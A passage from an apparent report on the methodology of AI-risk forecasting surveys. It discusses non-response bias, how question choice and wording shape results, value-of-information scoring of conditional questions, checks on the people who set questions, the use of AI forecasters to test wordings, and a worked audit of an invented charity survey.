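Cases like Dietterich's connect the two criticisms of the Expert Survey. He didn't answer the questions because he objected to them, so the choice of questions can change the results by changing who responds. An informal poll of non-respondents gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Of the 12 people who replied, two said they had declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI. Grace suggests that objections like these might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks that unlikely.

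If the 10% is right, roughly 1,570 of the about 15,700 people who received the 2023 survey and didn't respond stayed away because of their opinions. Assume that the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, 58% of whom put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Then even if all 1,570 would have put it below 5%, 53% of everyone invited would still have given at least 5%, and so the median would too. The poll was tiny, but objectors would have to be considerably more common than it suggests to bring the median below 5%.

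Respondents can also quit partway through. In 2023, 95% finished the survey, so few could have quit over the questions about extinction. That possibility is harder to rule out for 2022, when only 73% finished.

Another sceptic who left the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament said it "felt a bit like a push poll". This person completed the first stage, lost interest when nobody in the team discussed the questions, and asked to withdraw. If other sceptics also dropped out because they were tired of repeating their doubts, the final medians will lean towards the views of people who find the subject worthwhile, but one account isn't enough to tell how often that happened.

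In the institute's later adversarial collaboration, which Open Philanthropy also funded, sceptics' forecasts hardly moved after long exposure to such questions. These sceptics already had firm opinions, so newcomers might be easier to sway. But there is little sign here that the foundation's funding led sceptics to make alarming forecasts.

### The charge that measurable questions leave out severe risks

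The opposite criticism is that organisers favour rigour over relevance. Karger and colleagues imagine humanity unknowingly heading towards a great-power war in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people. In the years before the war, tournament organisers could ask hundreds of clear, scorable questions without asking about what was going to cause it.

Operators of prediction markets have another reason to avoid questions about distant disasters. Traders who bet on an event in 2100 must wait decades for their winnings, and those who bet on human extinction can never collect. Markets therefore work best for questions that settle soon, such as which company will have the top AI model next month.

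McCaslin and colleagues compared the topics of the questions from their interviews with those of popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

| Topic | Questions from interviews | Popular platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harms from AI | 20% | 7% |
| Faster AI progress | 36% | 48% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 24% | 33% |

Harm received about a third as much attention in the platforms' popular questions as in the interviews. This doesn't prove that the platforms neglect harm, because the interviewees are not a neutral standard. The experts interviewed were highly concerned about existential risk, and the interviewers asked specifically for events that would change an estimate of extinction risk. But the superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical, also found questions about concrete harms informative, though they were less interested than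 the experts in questions about alignment. Their interest in harm makes it harder to attribute the gap to the experts' worries.

The tournament is a clearer example of a measurable definition excluding a severe risk. Its organisers asked nothing about catastrophe or extinction from climate change, and published their reasons. A catastrophe had to kill a tenth of humanity within five years, and experts advised that climate change would do its damage too slowly and indirectly to qualify. Climate experts also told them in pilot interviews that extinction was extremely unlikely. The decision is defensible, and few organisers explain their omissions so openly. Yet a reader who saw only the list of catastrophic risks might conclude that climate change couldn't kill hundreds of millions of people even over a longer period, which the organisers hadn't ruled out.

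The same five-year limit would exclude an AI disaster that unfolded over decades, though nobody knows how much difference this made to the estimates.

Both criticisms apply to AI Digest's survey. People worried about AI chose its topics, but they asked only about measurable outcomes and not about how much damage AI would do.

### AI companies' influence on the questions

AI companies can influence a question set without writing any of it. Forecasters want questions with regular, published results, and companies decide which of their results to publish. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. It is easier to ask about a benchmark that appears in every announcement than about a dangerous ability that no company reports. Independent testing can fill some gaps, but it may cover only a few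 models. The year's result for RE-Bench came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have done better if anyone had tested them.

OpenAI had a more direct influence on the AI Digest survey. For the questions about its risk ratings, the company set the scale, rated its own models and could drop a category, as it did with persuasion in April 2025. It had an interest in low ratings because they would make its models look safer.

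Some respondents lowered their forecasts because they expected OpenAI to play down the risks, but all three of the remaining ratings rose. OpenAI could still have rated its models too low or too late. But in this case, adjusting for the company's interest made the forecasts less accurate.

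## Ways to test and broaden a set of questions

Before a survey goes out, its organisers can test whether people understand the questions and how much the wording affects the answers. Testing whether these are the right questions to ask is harder, and the methods for doing so are newer.

### Think-aloud interviews and wording experiments

Organisers can test their questions as AI Impacts does, in think-aloud interviews where test respondents explain their thinking as they answer. The interviewer should avoid clarifying anything, since real respondents won't have anyone to ask.

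Interviewing a few respondents can reveal a misreading that would go unnoticed in thousands of completed questionnaires. In a question about 2030, LEAP panel members were asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, and at least one superforecaster misread it. An answer of "20%" looks the same whether the person meant a share of the panel or the probability of the scenario. Someone who said aloud "I think rapid progress is about 20% likely" would have revealed the misreading. But interviews can't show how much a wording shifts the average answer, because people who understand one version don't know how they would have answered another.

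Researchers can measure how much wording shifts answers by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. AI Impacts randomizes separately at almost every stage of its survey, so the people who get either version of one question see much the same mix of versions of the others. This lets the team run several experiments on the same respondents.

The number of respondents needed depends on how small an effect the organisers want to detect. Suppose they compare the share of each group that puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two shares. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, each group needs about:

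n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the 2023 Expert Survey, the shares were 47% for "future AI advances" and 51% for loss of control. Reliably detecting this four-point gap takes about 2,450 people in each group (7.84 × 0.499 / 0.0016). At the survey's 15% response rate, the team would have needed more than 32,000 working email addresses, but it had only 18,459. A ten-point gap, from 47% to 57%, would take only about 390 people in each group.

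A test that splits a panel of 300 experts in half and gives each half a different wording of a question can reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more. If the test finds no effect, the wording could still have one large enough to change a study's main finding.

### How conditional trees work

A clear question may still give forecasters no useful information. McCaslin and colleagues tried out the conditional trees method between May 2022 and October 2023 as a way to find events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

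The researchers began with interviews of about an hour. Each expert brainstormed events that might happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would greatly raise the risk of extinction. They picked the best event, added detail, and said how likely extinction would be if that event happened. They then repeated the exercise for two later dates, usually following a scenario in which the danger kept growing. Experts who expected rapid progress found the default dates too late, so the interviewers began letting experts choose their own. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

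When the question writers added resolution criteria to these events, they looked for ways a question could resolve yes even if the event the expert had in mind didn't happen, or no even if it did. They also adjusted thresholds that made an event nearly certain or nearly impossible, because people learn little from an answer they already expect.

This produced 75 questions, too many for anyone to consider carefully. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, and colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well gave ratings on those experts' behalf. The researchers used both sets of ratings to make a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, while 11 worried experts each rated three or six of them. Respondents estimated the chance of the event in each question and the chance of extinction if it happened. Many contradicted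 themselves at first, and the survey prompted them to try again.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information (VOI). Write U for extinction and c for the event in the question:

VOI = P(c) × D[P(U | c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U | not c), P(U)]

D measures how far a forecast moves from p to q. Its full name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ln is the natural logarithm:

D[q, p] = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

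D is zero if the answer would leave the forecast unchanged. Learning whether extinction will happen has the highest possible VOI, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the person's current forecast. McCaslin and colleagues divide by this maximum, so each score is the percentage of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove.

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks some early warning sign is 20% likely and would raise their forecast to 15%. To be consistent, they must lower it to 2.5% if the sign doesn't appear, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. D is 0.070 for the rise and 0.008 for the fall, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.070 + 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.0204. The maximum VOI for someone at 5% is 0.1985, so the question would remove about 10% of their uncertainty.

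### How the new questions compared with existing ones

The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Of the 13 interview questions they rated carefully, nine scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

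The top question scored 6.34%. It was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk. The best platform question, about OpenAI announcing that it had solved superintelligence alignment, scored 0.28%.

The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions, because the same eight superforecasters helped to choose the shortlist and then rated it, whereas the platform questions were selected for popularity. As a check, the researchers included two randomly chosen interview questions from the bottom half of the first ranking. These scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than typical platform questions, so some of the advantage may come from filtering. However, two questions that had failed the first filter and that the researchers later restored, including the eventual winner, both scored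 higher than every platform question, so one-minute forecasts are evidently a poor way to find the best questions.

### Whose forecasts go into the formula

VOI describes what a particular person expects to learn. The worried experts and the sceptical superforecasters expected to learn from quite different questions.

| Event | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, no AGI exists that meets set tests of alignment | 0.37% | 14.71% |
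| AI matches human intelligence (a Metaculus question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting or travelling | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2030, experts judge that someone could soon make an extinction-level pathogen cheaply | 1.37% | 0.18% |

The Metaculus question ranked third among the 13 the experts rated. The headline result, that interview questions are nine times as informative, is based only on the superforecasters' answers.

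One person can also decide a ranking. The question about money, voting and travel came first among the superforecasters' 2030 questions because one respondent gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The formula gives that person a score of 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept the outlier because one unusual opinion in a tiny sample may represent a real faction of forecasters. Keeping it is reasonable when searching for ideas, but it makes the exact ranking unreliable. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant differences between the individual shortlisted questions in either group.

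VOI also does not measure which way a forecast would move. On average, the experts would be more worried if there were no aligned AGI by 2070, while the superforecasters would be less worried, perhaps because the superforecasters took this to mean no AGI at all. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Will Aldred questioned why the experts thought a frightening incident would make extinction more likely. Such an incident might show that AI was dangerous, but it might also persuade governments to act.

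The score also depends on the final question. People designing a survey to reduce uncertainty about extinction have no reason to include questions about surveillance or unemployment unless they bear on extinction. Nobody knows whether people will change their minds as much as they predict, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking them again once the 2030 questions have resolved.

### Proposals from 2022

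In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed a more competitive version of conditional trees. Teams of skilled forecasters would each design a tree of linked questions, and an independent team would try to predict the tree's forecasts. The proposal uses reciprocal scoring, in which organisers randomly assign top forecasters to separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median answer. Teams would learn their scores within days, even on a question about 2100. They would first practise on games such as *Battleship*, where researchers can calculate the best possible questions and compare the teams' questions with them.

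To judge a tree before any of its questions settle, Karger and colleagues propose an "evidence ratio". For an early event A and a later event X, it is:

Evidence ratio = |mean P(X | A) − mean P(X | not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation)

Each mean is an average across forecasters. The standard deviation measures how much forecasters disagree about X within each branch, and ε is a small constant. In one of the paper's examples, A is AI scoring above 70% on a software engineering test by 2030, and X is world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045. The forecast for X is 45% if A happens and 10% if it doesn't. If forecasters' answers had a standard deviation of 10 points in each branch, the ratio would be about 35 / 10 = 3.5. When A is the Red Sox winning the World Series, the forecast for X is 15% either way, so the ratio is zero.

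The ratio is useful for finding events that forecasters interpret in the same way, but it has two weaknesses that VOI avoids. It doesn't depend on how likely A is, so a very improbable event can score well. It also penalises disagreement. In the adversarial collaboration, participants disagreed about whether very fast economic growth would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Averaging their forecasts would cancel out much of the effect and lower the ratio, even though the answer mattered to many of them.

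Karger and colleagues also suggest a randomised trial of whether policymakers change their minds more readily after seeing forecasts from trees with high ratios than forecasts from a loose collection of public questions. This would test whether better questions help the policymakers they are meant for, which neither formula can do.

### Checks on the people who set the questions

With all these methods, someone still chooses the experts, the final question and the shortlist. The table lists some ways to limit that person's influence.

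| Check | Status | Bias it addresses | Main cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing camps write questions together | Tried | One camp deciding what matters | Many hours from both camps | Invite weak opponents, or veto awkward questions |
| Outsiders nominate questions, and organisers publish those they reject | Nominations tried; full list of rejections only proposed | Blind spots and unexplained omissions | Staff time | Flood the form with nominations, or give vague reasons for rejection |
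| Compare the questions with a risk taxonomy | Tried in part | Missing topics | Sorting every question by topic | Pick a taxonomy with the same gaps, or add token questions |
| Have different people write and judge questions | Tried | Rulings that suit the writers | Fees and slower decisions | Choose a friendly judge |
| Register questions and planned headlines in advance | Analysis plans tried; headlines only proposed | Choosing the most striking result afterwards | Less freedom to lead with surprises | Register many possible headlines |
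| Report the range across wordings | Tried | Quoting only the most convenient version | More respondents and a less quotable result | Test only versions that are nearly identical |

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration is the best example of opposing camps working on questions together. Its organisers still chose which of the participants' ideas to develop, and the best question would have reduced the disagreement by only about 5%. The camps also formed around one issue, extinction risk, so neither represented people whose main worry is discrimination or surveillance. Joint writing stops either camp from controlling the questions, but whoever decides which camps to invite can still control them.

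Publishing rejected nominations would help with that problem and take little work. If 20 people had proposed a question about surveillance and the organisers had rejected it, readers could see that and judge the reasons. LEAP accepts suggestions from anyone, so its organisers could start publishing rejected ones without changing how they choose questions.

A coverage audit can compare a question set with experts' concerns as well as with a published taxonomy. A member of McCaslin's team checked 31 ideas about alignment from the interviews against existing platform questions and found that only two were fully or mostly covered. One person's ratings are weak evidence, and a second rater who didn't know which ideas came from the interviews would have made the result more convincing.

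*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats coverage as an unsolved problem. It notes that many entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository overlap, so the share of entries a survey covers could be misleading. It also describes a method for working out what could go wrong from an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. This might reveal dangers missing from existing lists. But the paper concentrates on catastrophic misuse and loss of control and leaves out job losses and biased algorithms, so anyone who used its scope as the standard for an audit would judge a survey without those topics complete.

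Having different people write and judge the questions matters most when a question is vague or the judge has something to gain. In AI Digest's survey, OpenAI's ratings of its own models settled the questions about risk levels. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But an independent judge still has to follow the written criteria, so a writer who wants a "yes" can set a threshold that events are almost sure to pass.

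The 2023 Expert Survey's team registered its analysis plan, but the plan didn't determine which result would make the headlines. Organisers could also register their headline result in advance, with a statement as simple as "we will lead with the median answer to question 3, whatever it is". They could still report surprises if they labelled them as unplanned. Journalists could ignore the plan, but readers could easily check whether a headline result was the one the organisers had registered.

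A team that already runs wording experiments can easily report the range of results across wordings. The Expert Survey's abstract gives such a range for the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome. The range covers only the wordings the team tests, so it is most useful when critics of the survey have written one of them.

### AI forecasters as testers

AI systems have made it much easier to try out questions. In November 2026, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that AI couldn't compete on social and political questions, but now thinks it is close to human performance (*Tetlock Among the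 Machines*, 2026).

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest direct comparison between human forecasters and bots. A team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to rule out luck. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described a forecast by one of these systems that took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, a question writer could try 50 wordings for $400. A wording experiment that paid 4,900 researchers $50 each, the Expert Survey's rate, would cost $245,000.

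An AI forecaster's response to a phrase doesn't show how human experts would respond to it, but it can help show whether a change in wording changes the event being forecast. If careful AI forecasts barely differ between two resolution rules but human answers differ a lot, the humans are probably responding to how the question sounds. If the AI forecasts differ too, the rules may describe events with different probabilities.

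AI forecasters can also check whether answers are consistent with each other. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) took existing questions and had an AI model write related ones: the opposite event, a full set of alternatives, and broader and narrower versions. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% than by at least 1%. When the researchers put such questions separately to a forecaster based on GPT-5.1, its answers often broke these rules. They then trained a second model to read the reasoning behind each set of forecasts and reconcile the forecasts. This reduced the violations by 82% to 90% and the Brier score by 9.3%.

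Forecasts can be consistent without being accurate. When Yuan and colleagues simply moved the forecasts to the nearest consistent set, they removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. An untrained model also removed every contradiction, but made the Brier score 4% worse.

Other researchers have found fewer problems. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) concludes that most of the models it tested were reliable when the prompt was reworded and correctly handled the relationships between mutually exclusive and nested events. Yuan and colleagues asked each question separately, and a model may do better when it is given the related events together. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that training a small model to forecast made its answers more consistent across paraphrases of a question, but made it worse at some checks involving opposite events.

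According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts he spoke to still rated it below top superforecasters. Conditional trees depend on conditional forecasts, so it would be premature to let AI replace the people who rate the questions. The institute is studying the problem with the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with the real world.

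### Questions written by AI

AI can also write forecasting questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 starting texts, mostly news articles, and asked them to propose questions about events in the following months. The agents wrote 14,073 questions. Other agents checked these for quality, ambiguity and whether they could be resolved, and 1,499 passed. In a sample, human forecasters accepted 75.2% and rejected most of the rest as trivial or uninteresting. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions were impossible to resolve properly, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

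The system is good at avoiding badly written questions, but it doesn't ensure a balanced set. Bosse and colleagues started it from news articles and company forecasts because AI models asked for varied ideas tend to repeat themselves. As a result, the questions reflect what was in the news. Diplomacy over the Gaza war makes up 8.1% of them, and hurricanes and other extreme weather make up 5.6%. None of the 12 main topics is AI. All the questions also had to resolve within about three months. Someone who wanted to find neglected dangers could start the same system from entries in a risk taxonomy and give the questions longer to resolve.

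The greater worry is that many AI forecasters could make the same mistake. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the average error of N forecasters is:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error variance to 64% of a single forecaster's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 60%. Models that learned from much of the same text and search the same websites may well have highly correlated errors. Adding weaker models can also make the combined forecast less accurate. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points worse than the professionals, while the ten best bots nearly matched them.

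AI progress seems to be one of these shared blind spots. Alexander says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, and it solved one in September. Some experts he spoke to doubt that this is a special failing. But if 50 wordings of a question about AI progress all produce low forecasts, the forecasts could agree because they all share the same error.

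AI and human reviewers can also miss the same mistake. Large language models wrote most of the first draft of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers then checked and revised it. The published version still wrongly says that the Expert Survey's question about full automation of labor required economic deployment.

### Auditing an invented survey

Suppose a charity that campaigns on AI safety plans to ask 400 AI researchers five questions. It hopes to announce that "most experts fear an AI catastrophe".

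| Draft question | Problem | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| In what year will AI be able to do most jobs? | No way to answer "never"; "most jobs" could mean most occupations or most workers | Give the chance that AI could do at least half of today's occupations by 2040, and by 2070 |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe: under 10%, 10–30%, 30–60% or over 60%? | No definition or deadline; three of the four options are 10% or higher | Give the chance that AI causes more than a million deaths in any five-year period before 2050 |
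| If AI becomes smarter than people, how likely is it to wipe us out by 2100? For comparison, the chance of being killed by lightning is 1 in 300,000. | The condition may disappear from the headline; the example suggests a tiny answer | Ask for the chance of the condition as well, and remove the example |
| What worries you most: AI weapons, engineered viruses, rogue AI or something else? | The list contains only extreme dangers | Ask half the respondents an open question, and give the other half a list based on a taxonomy |
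| Will AI cause a serious accident by 2028? Our staff will decide. | "Serious" is vague, and the judges have a stake in the answer | Require at least 100 deaths that an official investigation attributes to an AI failure, and appoint an outside judge |

The answer options in the draft's second question probably raise estimates, while the lightning example in the third probably lowers them. A coverage audit would also show that the draft has no questions about privacy, discrimination or misinformation, and gives respondents no way to say that AI might prevent deaths. The charity could invite a critic of its work to write two more questions, and could publish any suggestions it rejects.

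The charity could then hold eight think-aloud interviews and try six wordings of each of the five revised questions on three AI forecasters. At $8 each, those 90 forecasts would cost $720. Suppose the AI forecasts for the accident question average 85% when the threshold is one death and 20% when it is 100 deaths. The charity would then know that its choice of threshold could affect the answers more than anything respondents believe about AI, and it could ask about both thresholds.

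A sample of 400 respondents is enough for one wording experiment with two groups of 200, which could reliably detect a gap of about 14 percentage points in the share giving at least 10%. The charity should use it on the catastrophe question, because the headline will come from that question. One group could answer in percentages and the other in odds, with no examples for either. Before sending the survey, the charity would register a plan to lead with both medians. If they were 5% and 1 in 2,000, it would have to publish them side by side and could not announce that most experts fear a catastrophe.
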